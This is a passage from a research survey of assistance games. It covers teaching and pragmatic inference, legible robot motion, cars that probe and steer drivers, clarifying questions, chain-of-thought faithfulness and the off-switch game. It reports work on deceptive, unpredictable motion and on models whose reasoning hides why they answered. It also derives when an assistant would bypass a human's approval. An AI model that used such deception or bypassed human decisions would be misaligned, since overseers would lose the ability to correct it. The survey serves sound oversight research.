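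In the solution to the game with a sandwich and tomato soup, the assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. Meanwhile the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone. But a sandwich takes three units of ingredients and soup takes four, so two cooks need two steps for either, and the sandwich leaves one of them free for a step. If there are only two steps, a human who wants soup has to start adding ingredients right away, so waiting is good evidence that she wants a sandwich. Adding bread would be weaker evidence because soup needs it too.

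### Is it the teaching or the interpretation that helps?

Malik and colleagues then paired different humans and assistants in a version with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of games in which each pair made the right dish. "Errors" means that a simulated human is Boltzmann-rational instead of perfectly rational.

| Simulated human | Pragmatic assistant, expects no errors | Pragmatic assistant, expects errors | Literal assistant, expects no errors | Literal assistant, expects errors |
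|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, makes errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, makes errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour matters much more here than the assistant's. When she teaches, a literal assistant does as well as a pragmatic one unless it expects her to make errors. It then does worse, perhaps because it treats an informative action as a possible mistake. When she doesn't teach, no assistant does better than 74%. A larger test, which included humans with a bias towards waiting, gave similar results.

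So it matters whether real people teach. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual assistants, one pragmatic and one literal. The assistant moved first and the participant saw its move before choosing her own, but the task had two steps, so her first action could still inform the assistant's second. The researchers told participants which assistant was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would only watch.

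Across all the games, the pragmatic assistant was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes, but there was little difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both assistants, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Ten of the participants had technical backgrounds, the task was short, and the labels may have affected both how people played and which assistant they preferred.

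### When literal inference leaves the human powerless

A literal assistant did well in the kitchen example because a teaching human could always find an action that it would interpret correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which no such action exists. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one block and then the assistant adds another, each placing it either at the side or on top. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

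A human working alone on the low shape would always place her block at the side. If she wanted the tall shape, she might equally well start with the side or the top. If b is the prior probability of the low shape, a literal assistant that sees a side block therefore updates to

b′ = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is the most she can convey, even if the assistant thinks she never makes errors. With a prior of 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33. The assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she places her block on top instead, the assistant is sure that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Either way, she can't prevent the pair from building the tall shape. The same happens for any prior below ⅓.

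More generally, suppose an action is one of k best actions for her goal and one of m best actions for the only alternative, where k is no larger than m. The literal belief in her goal can rise no higher than mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If the two goals have the same best actions, it doesn't rise at all.

Pragmatic inference removes the ceiling by adding two further levels of reasoning:

- H0 is a human who works alone and ignores the assistant.
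- R1 is a literal assistant that thinks it is watching H0. It usually picks the better response but sometimes errs.
- H2 is a human who expects to work with R1 and chooses her action with its response in mind.
- R3 is a pragmatic assistant that thinks it is watching H2.

Only R3 ever acts in the real game. The other three are steps in its reasoning.

If the prior is again 0.2 and R1 is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it has a 34% chance of adding another side block after a side block, and a 12% chance of adding another top block after a top block. If H2 wants the low shape, a side block is worth 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 and a top block −2 × 0.12 = −0.24. If she wants the tall shape, a side block is worth 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 and a top block 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. So she adds a side block when she wants the low shape and a top block when she wants the tall one. As H2's error rate falls towards zero, R3 becomes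 certain of the goal after a single action, whatever its prior was.

This depends on R3 modelling R1 as making errors. If R1 never erred, H2 would get 0 from either action when she wanted the low shape and 2 from either when she wanted the tall one, so she would have no reason to prefer one signal to the other. If R1's errors are rare, her preference is weak, and R3 has to assume that she acts on tiny differences in value. H2 needs a β of about 2.7 for R3 to infer from a side block that the low shape is more likely when R1's β is 1, and about 545 when R1's β is 10. Designers can choose R1's β because R1 is hypothetical, but their choice affects how much R3 infers from a real person's actions.

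One round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair in what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games, which meet two conditions. First, every goal has at least one best teaching action and no action is best for two goals, so H2's policy is separating. Second, after any of these actions, the pair can still get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better than that, so the result is optimal for the whole game and not just for the next step. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

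These conditions are hard to meet. A game with more goals than human actions fails the first, because some goals must share an action. Laidlaw and colleagues' version of Minecraft has over 20,000 actions but far more possible houses. The office-supplies game fails both conditions, because its three actions must cover a range of preferences and a human with θ = 0.49 gives up some reward to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which goals share a best teaching action to future work, and they test their method only in simulation, on the two shapes.

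They call the pragmatic assistant corrigible because the human can get either shape built, whatever the prior. This is a narrower property than letting her stop or reverse the assistant's decision. She can steer the assistant only by acting before it does, and she has no say after it moves.

### What if the human isn't teaching?

Pragmatic inference can mislead an assistant if the human chose her action without thinking about how the assistant would interpret it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of someone who walks on a pavement beside some grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching may still take the pavement half the time, whereas a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that grass is allowed. When it sees her on the pavement, a literal assistant lowers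 that probability to ⅓, while a pragmatic assistant lowers it to zero. If grass is allowed and she wasn't teaching, the pragmatic assistant is now wrongly certain that it is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the four combinations have a fixed order. Write H₀ for a human who doesn't teach, R₀ for the literal assistant that best responds to her, H₁ for a human who teaches R₀, and R₁ for the pragmatic assistant that best responds to H₁. (This R₁ corresponds to R3 above.) Then

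U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is a best response to H₁. The second holds because the human teaches only if teaching helps with R₀, and the third because R₀ is a best response to H₀. So a literal assistant with a human who teaches never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a human who doesn't.

The blocks show how much is at stake. These are the expected payoffs with a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, if none of the players makes errors:

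| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Human doesn't teach | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A pragmatic assistant is better here only if more than half of the people it works with teach. If the low shape is rarer, with a prior of 0.1, more than 78% of them have to teach.

Milli and Dragan tested the theory on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which made eight possible sets of rules. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group learned that another person would watch the route and then play a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their bonus. This second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles. According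 to Ho and Griffiths, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm estimated the rules better from these routes than from the first group's, so the teaching helped a literal learner.

As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant paired with people who weren't teaching inferred the rules less accurately than the literal assistant paired with people who were. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic assistant did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference wasn't significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one, so it failed to do better with real teachers because they differ from the model.

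One difference is that people vary, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people the researchers asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of the result. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

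A more accurate model of people didn't solve the problem either. A model that allowed each action to come from a mixture of teaching and not teaching predicted the routes much better, but the assistant's inferences were no more accurate. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict actions better and infer goals worse. Six of the example's nine observations come from one goal and three from the other, but the assistant treats the goals as equally likely. If its prior matched those frequencies, the model that predicts actions better would also infer goals better. The danger is real, but in this example it depends on the assistant also having the wrong prior.

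The kitchen simulations partly support the objection. When the human made errors and didn't teach, the literal assistant that expected this succeeded 48% of the time, while the two pragmatic assistants succeeded 36% and 41% of the time. When she made no errors, one pragmatic assistant succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the literal assistant matched to her. A true best response to her behavior can't do worse on average than another assistant, so that lead is probably noise.

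Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not its model of the human is right, a pragmatic assistant responds more to what she does and so gives her more control over the outcome. The blocks example supports the claim about control. A human who wants the low shape fails with a literal assistant whatever she does. With a pragmatic assistant, failures happen only when someone who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side, and she can avoid them by putting it on top.

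"More responsive" describes this poorly, though, because the pragmatic assistant places its block at the side whatever she does, while the literal assistant varies its response and so cancels out her choice. Control is useful only to someone who understands what her action will lead to, so the reply is strongest for experienced users and much weaker for first-time users. It also doesn't explain why the pragmatic assistant gained nothing from the people who were trying to teach.

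Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach instead of making them assume more about their teachers. Another option is to learn from data how people behave, so that the assistant's model of people doesn't have to assume that everyone teaches or that nobody does. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 Minecraft building sessions, half of the sessions alone and half with a human helper. Models that assumed people were maximising reward predicted their actions poorly and built much faster than they did. Models that only imitated people predicted well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning matched people reasonably well in both actions and speed, and the researchers used it to train their assistant. In a study with real players, participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned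 by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

### When the assistant sees the action late or not at all

This teaching works only if the assistant sees the human's action before choosing its own. In the office-supplies game, an assistant that sees nothing must rely on its prior. It makes 50 of each item, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. The human has no reason to teach, so she makes two of whichever item she prefers, which is worth 1.5 on average. The total is 51.5. Seeing an expert's action raises the total to 69.0, while seeing a teacher's action raises it only slightly more, to 69.3.

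The total is also 51.5 if both move at once and the game then ends. If the game continues, the assistant learns from the human's action one step late, and the loss depends on whether it has something useful to do in the meantime. In the kitchen it can prepare the meat. In Minecraft, where both players also act at once, it can dig a foundation before it knows much about the house, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing what the human wants.

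The blocks are an exception. An assistant that saw nothing and always placed its block at the side would earn 2.0, as long as the human knew this. The literal assistant, which watches her and draws the wrong conclusion, earns 1.6.

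## When the assistant acts first: legible action, probing and questions

An assistant that acts before the human must rely on its prior belief alone, but its first action can do more than earn reward directly. The human may see the action and plan around it, and her reaction may reveal something about her. The action may also be a question.

### Showing the human what comes next

Suppose a human and a robot assistant are clearing a table, and the robot reaches towards two bottles that stand close together. The human wants to pick up the other one, so she has to work out which bottle the robot is reaching for. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties of such a movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define motion as legible if it lets an observer infer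 the goal quickly and confidently, and as predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. They compare legible motion to handwriting, which people make an effort to write more clearly when someone else has to read it.

In their model, the human expects efficient movement. Let V_G(q) be the lowest cost of getting from position q to goal G. After the arm has moved from its start S to a point Q, she believes that

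P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) · P(G).

A goal becomes more probable the more the movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching it. The legibility score of a path is the average probability that she assigns to the true goal, G\*, as she watches:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement because almost any path makes the goal clear by the end. For a movement that lasts until T, f(t) could be T − t.

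In this example, the arm starts at (0, 0), the bottles are at (−1.5, 4) and (1.5, 4), and the assistant is reaching for the one on the right. The human initially thinks both are equally likely, and V_G(q) is half the squared distance from q to G. The odds of right over left are then e³ˣ, where x is the arm's sideways position. Moving forward gives her no information, because it lowers V_G equally for both bottles. The table compares a straight reach with one that bulges half a unit to the right at its midpoint.

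| Probability she assigns to the right bottle | Start | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight reach | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Curved reach | 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

With T − t as the weight, the straight reach has a legibility score of 0.77 and the curved one 0.87. If the penalty for a movement is half its squared speed added up over time, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's own example, the curved reach has a penalty about 7% higher. The straight reach is the most efficient and the most predictable, but the curved one is more legible.

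A bulge five times as wide scores 0.96 and has almost three times the cost of the straight reach. The score keeps rising as the arm swings out farther. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals, their method for improving the score can push the path arbitrarily far from what anyone would expect. The human in the model considers only the two bottles, but a real person may decide that the assistant is broken or doing something else entirely. They therefore cap the cost of the path at a value β and trust the model only below it.

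Exaggerating a motion also stops helping when other possible goals lie on both sides of the intended one. If the assistant is reaching for the middle of three bottles, a straight reach is both the most legible and the most predictable, because a swerve either way would suggest a different bottle.

### Do people read the movements correctly?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants rated how well the movement matched their expectations. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation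 in scores.

People also rated the predictable movements as more expected, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but this didn't hold for HERB. In a follow-up, five more people were asked how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and they gave five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. This is a serious problem for the method, because the formula depends on what the human regards as efficient, and people may not agree on that when the machine is unfamiliar.

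In a second experiment, 297 people watched a dot follow one of seven paths, each with a higher cap (β) on its cost than the last. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, though Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to fall. The distribution of answers suggested that the score missed confusion partway along paths with very large swings, because people either guessed at once or waited until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the path. They guessed more accurately and confidently with β at 40 than with the straight path or with β at 320. At 320, they were also more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

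*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion helps people get work done. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a robot, which fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected the ingredients for that colour. When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible than with predictable motion, but there was no difference when the cups were far apart. Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion to both predictable motion and motion that only avoided collisions.

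The whole task didn't get significantly faster, though. Some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up part of the time they had saved. So early information helps less if the human doesn't yet trust her reading of it.

Participants also tended to say that the legible motion was what they would have expected. But sixteen other people, who watched videos instead of making tea, chose the predictable motion as the expected one about 70% of the time. People who found a motion easy to work with seem to have decided afterwards that it had been natural.

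All of this assumes that the human has a good view. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier methods assumed an all-seeing observer, and they add the observer's viewpoint to the calculation. A swing to the right is little help to someone looking along the line of the swing, because the movement is hard to see from there.

### The same inference with the roles reversed

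Legible action and pedagogic action use the same calculation. In both, the player who knows something gives up a little efficiency so that the other player, who updates by Bayes' rule, reaches the right answer sooner. The legibility model treats the human as a literal observer, so the assistant has the role the human had when she taught a literal assistant.

The reversal is incomplete because a human who teaches knows θ, whereas an assistant that acts first doesn't. The assistant can be legible about which bottle it is about to pick up, but not about which bottle she wants. It can show her only its current guess about θ. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) considers this problem for a robot that puts away dishes. The robot is confident that it should stack them but unsure how high above the table to carry them, and its owner has no way of knowing this. The paper proposes that the robot choose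 questions that both fill gaps in its knowledge and show her what it has learned. If she sees that it has learned the wrong thing, she can correct it before it touches the dishes.

The trade-off also applies to whole policies, which a follower must often infer from the leader's past behaviour. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) examines when the leader should accept a worse strategy because it is easier to infer. In its driving experiment, after every encounter with an autonomous car, people estimated how likely the car was to stop.

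### Acting to see how the human reacts

Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other drivers will go and stayed out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, start from the fact that drivers respond to what the car does. Write x for the positions and speeds of both vehicles, u for the car's planned actions and v for the driver's. The car chooses

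u\* = the u that maximises R_car(x, u, v\*(u)), where v\*(u) = the v that maximises R_driver(x, u, v).

This makes the car a Stackelberg leader. The car and the driver have different payoffs, so this isn't an assistance game, but an assistant that moves first would face the same nested problem. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's payoff from human driving.

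The resulting plans look like things drivers do on purpose. The car merges in front of another driver to make her slow down, blocks two lanes so that she moves to a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that she goes first. The optimisation produces these manoeuvres because the car predicts that they will work, although nobody programmed them as signals. In a user study, they tended to produce the intended reactions.

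The car needs to know what kind of driver it is dealing with, and it can use its own actions to find out. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, give it a belief b(φ) about the driver's type φ, such as attentive or distracted. Its reward at each step is then

H(b before) − H(b after) + λ · (its ordinary driving reward), with H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ).

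H is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty, so the first part rewards the car for becoming more certain. The second part includes avoiding collisions.

Suppose the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, either type drives on as before, so the car learns nothing. If it edges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The probability that she is attentive rises to 82% if she brakes and falls to 11% if she doesn't. On average this leaves about 0.6 bits of uncertainty, so the nudge provides about 0.4 bits of information.

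Eight people in their twenties drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The autonomous car probed them by edging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. It distinguished attentive from distracted drivers more accurately than a car that only watched, and it adjusted what it did next, for example by returning to its own lane when the driver seemed distracted. A later article that combines the two projects, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that probing also made the car more efficient. The sample was small, and someone playing a phone game is about as distracted as a driver can get, so subtler differences between people would be harder to detect.

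### What the driver has to see

Both planners assume that the driver knows everything the car will do over the next few moments before she chooses her own actions. A real driver sees only what the car has done so far. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) makes the weaker assumption that, at each step, the driver sees the car's current action and responds to it before the next step begins.

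The probing model's treatment of distraction is odder. A driver looking at her phone has often not seen the car move, but the model represents her as someone who sees the car's plan perfectly and cares less about crashing. This may be good enough for telling distracted drivers from attentive ones, since she doesn't brake in either case. But the difference could matter a lot for deciding what to do next, because someone who hasn't noticed the car might respond to a horn, while someone who doesn't mind a collision might not.

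The model also assumes that the driver's type doesn't change. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive if a car keeps testing her, and that they hadn't examined whether people accept being probed.

### From probing to steering

The leader's equation doesn't require the driver's reaction to be good for her. The designer chooses R_car, and the planner finds whatever actions get the reaction that R_car rewards. Probing makes this easier. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) has the car probe a driver to improve its model of her, then use the model to influence her. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) plan movements that persuade a driver at an intersection to adopt the intention the car prefers, though they tested them only in simulation.

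*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) rewarded an autonomous car for slowing a human down without a collision, while the human earned points for making progress. Forty-five people chose their moves in an online survey and ten drove a simulator, each for 36 encounters. At first, the car often got them to yield. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often and the simulator drivers got significantly further. The roundabout was an exception online, because people had rarely yielded there from the start.

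So the leader's advantage shrank as people learned its policy. Sagheb and colleagues propose to restore the advantage by making the car harder to predict, and one of their methods is designed to leave people unsure whether the car's objective includes avoiding collisions. This is the opposite of legibility, and it is mathematically easy because an assistant that can calculate how to reveal its goal can also calculate how to hide it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same formalism to deception.

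In an assistance game, the car would have no reason to slow down a human who benefits from going fast, because it shares her payoff. It would still influence her behavior whenever it calculated that doing so would make her better off, based on a belief about θ that may be wrong.

### Asking now, later or not at all

An assistant that can talk can learn more gently by asking questions, but the human has to be able to answer them. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) presents a method that chooses questions by weighing the robot's uncertainty against the human's, and determines when further questions would be redundant or too burdensome. In simulations and a user study, the robot learned people's preferences faster when it asked questions they found easy.

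*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) examines the timing of questions. In a two-phase design, the human first answers questions or gives other feedback. The assistant then acts on what it has learned, and learns nothing more. Shah and colleagues show that this design is equivalent to an assistance game in which all communication must come before any work. Without this restriction, the assistant can mix communication with work.

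In one published example, an assistant has to make dough, add an apple, blueberry or cherry filling, and bake the pie. It doesn't know which filling the human wants, and she is busy. The sensible plan is to make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she is free.

Suppose she is busy for three steps. Making dough takes three, asking takes one, and filling and baking take two. A two-phase assistant waits for her, asks, and only then starts on the dough, so the pie takes nine steps. An assistant that makes the dough while it waits finishes in six. It could save another step by guessing, but if the fillings are equally likely, it would make the wrong pie two times out of three. Making the dough first is also good because it rules out no filling. If the assistant had started by stoning cherries, her answer might have come too late.

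Interleaving also lets the assistant skip questions that turn out not to matter. In another version, the human wants apple pie, but some apples may have worms, and the assistant doesn't know whether she wants wormy apples in the compost or the trash. Suppose one bag in five has worms, the two preferences are equally likely, and reward falls by 4 if the assistant uses the wrong bin and by 1 if it asks a question.

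- If the assistant asks before it opens the bag, it always pays 1.
- If it never asks, it guesses wrong half the time when there are worms, and loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 on average.
- If it asks only when it finds worms, it pays 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average.

A two-phase assistant would do best not to ask, and would sometimes put worms in the wrong bin. An interleaved assistant always uses the right bin and loses half as much on average. In general, an assistant should ask when the expected improvement in its next choices is greater than the penalty for asking. Here an answer is worth 0.4 before the assistant opens the bag and 2 once it has seen a worm.

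This advantage requires the human to be available when the question comes up. If she is about to leave for the day, the assistant has to ask early or act without an answer. The interleaved assistant also has to plan around answers it might get later, which is computationally harder than fixing an estimate of θ and acting on it.

### Language models that ask first

Chatbots face the same choice whenever a request is ambiguous. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, discourages clarifying questions. Raters usually judge a single response, so they don't see the later answer that makes a question valuable, and a question on its own rarely looks as helpful as an answer.

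*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Knox and Choi, simulates how a conversation would continue after each possible response and rates the response by the simulated outcome. A clarifying question can then earn credit for the better answer that follows. Models trained this way were about 5% better at recovering the answers wanted by people who interpreted a question differently.

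*CollabLLM*, also from 2025, applies the same idea to longer tasks. Wu and colleagues rewarded a model for the estimated effect of each reply on the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with its help, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. The model's questions therefore seem to have saved more time than they took to answer.

An assistant also needs to know when to ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, from the same year, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents instructions with important details missing. The agents did much better when they could get the details from a simulated user. But they had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to ask when they needed to.

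### Can people follow a model's plan?

A language model can also be legible through words instead of movements, by writing out its plan or reasoning before it acts. This gives the human a chance to object, but it works only if she can understand the text and the text is a good guide to what the model will do.

Neither is guaranteed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested the first in a 2025 study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained models on several kinds of written reasoning and had 100 people rate how easy each kind was to interpret. The best models were trained on reasoning taken directly from DeepSeek R1, which people found the hardest to interpret. We therefore can't expect training for performance alone to produce reasoning that people can follow.

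Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025. They added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader could have understood every line of the reasoning without learning why the model gave its answer.

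Both models are old by now, and newer ones may do better or worse. Deciding what to measure is a more lasting problem. Dragan and Srinivasa's score measures the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal while there is still time to react, rather than how clear the movement looks. An equivalent test for language models would stop the text partway, ask readers what the model is about to do, and compare their answers with what it does.

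## When the assistant proposes and the human can stop it

An assistant can move first and still leave the decision to the human if it proposes an action and waits for her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to find out when an assistant would choose to do this.

The assistant can act straight away, which is worth U to both players, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action to the human and wait. She then either allows the action or switches the assistant off, with the same payoffs. She knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it.

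### Why an uncertain assistant waits

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. An assistant that decides alone has to make one choice for every possible value of U, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative. If acting looks good on average, Δ is the expected loss the human prevents by stopping bad actions. If acting looks bad on average, Δ is the expected gain the assistant would have missed by switching itself off.

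Suppose an assistant wants to delete some old files. With probability 0.7 the human is glad to be rid of them (U = 10), and with probability 0.3 she still needs them (U = −20). Deleting them immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for her response is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she stops the deletion if she needs the files. The incentive to wait is 6, the expected loss that waiting avoids (0.3 × 20).

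The assistant has an incentive to wait for the human's decision only because that decision depends on U. If the assistant were instead switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5, which is less than the value of acting immediately.

The assistant's incentive to ask also shrinks as it becomes more confident that its action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob might book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, booking immediately is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Rob still asks in the second case, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so, compared with 8 in the first.

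### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice about the files with probability ε, waiting is worth 7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε. This is better than acting as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. For the confident version of Rob, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so he should book without asking once Alice is wrong more than 1.2% of the time. Neth points out that the error could also come from a noisy channel that turns her "yes" into a "no".

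Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, separate the two mistakes she can make. For any belief and any pattern of errors, waiting is worth

p₊ · r₊ · e₊ + p₋ · (1 − r₋) · e₋.

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that U is positive or negative, e₊ and e₋ are its average values in those two cases, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that she then chooses correctly. (The theorem as printed has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof has the right term.)

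For the files, this comes to 7r₊ − 6(1 − r₋). If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting. Her carelessness then gives the assistant no reason to bypass her, although it makes her useless as a safeguard. Waiting can be worse than acting only if she blocks some good actions. Even if she never lets a harmful deletion through, the assistant should bypass her once she blocks more than six in seven of the harmless ones. This result is uncomfortable because someone who blocks a lot may have good reasons that the assistant's model leaves out.

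Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) the rate at which it rises with U. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the assistant's best guess).

The first term is what the assistant gains by waiting because the human's decisions aren't random, and the second is what it would lose by waiting if they were. An uncertain assistant with a perceptive human therefore waits, while a confident assistant with an erratic human doesn't. Their example of the second case is an autonomous car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

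A designer might try to make the assistant wait for approval more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this lowered the payoff, and the loss grew with the number of available actions. The assistant still has to choose which action to propose, and it chooses badly when it is too uncertain.

Neth also objects that the derivation assumes the assistant maximises expected payoff and is sure that it will update by Bayes' rule. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and an assistant that follows one of them may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also intractable in general, and an assistant that might update wrongly can have reason to turn down free information. The theorem doesn't cover such assistants, though they wouldn't necessarily resist a shutdown.

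### When the human speaks first

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the human an earlier move, in which she sends the assistant some of her preferences, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The assistant uses them to estimate how much she would like a new recipe. It can then cook the new recipe, stick to the usual one, or defer to her. If it defers, she either allows the new recipe or switches the assistant off.

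The table shows when deferring is the assistant's best choice.

| | Assistant is still uncertain after the message | Assistant is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Always | Ties with the best alternative |
| Human sometimes errs | If the value of her knowledge outweighs her errors | Never |

These results assume that messages don't lower the payoff. Suppose instead that each message lowers it by c. The loss from the first message doesn't affect the assistant's choice, because it is the same whatever the assistant does next. But deferring takes one more message than acting. A certain assistant therefore never defers, even to a human who makes no errors, because the extra message breaks the tie between deferring and acting. An uncertain assistant defers only if it expects to gain more than c. In the files example, asking is worth 7 − c and acting is worth 1, so asking is better if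 c is below 6. If the human also makes errors, the condition becomes 13ε + c < 6.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise messages. But most of the penalty reflects the time and attention that messages take from the human, and she can't decide that they will take none.

They also look at humans who can't always rank two options. In one version, the human can't tell two recipes apart if their values differ by less than some limit. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, one for each recipe, both slightly reduced as a penalty for her indecision. An assistant that is certain of the values shouldn't defer when the recipes are that close. An uncertain one might, depending on how it compares a pair of payoffs with a single number. It defers less often if it uses the worse of the two payoffs than if it uses the better.

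In another version, she has several aims that can conflict, such as taste and health. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one, or if it wins under a similar rule. If she makes no errors, no alternative beats deferring. This result is weaker than it sounds because often no option beats any other, and then the theory doesn't determine what the assistant should do. Benavoli and colleagues expect that several aims would be harder to learn and would lead the assistant to defer more often, but they don't prove it.

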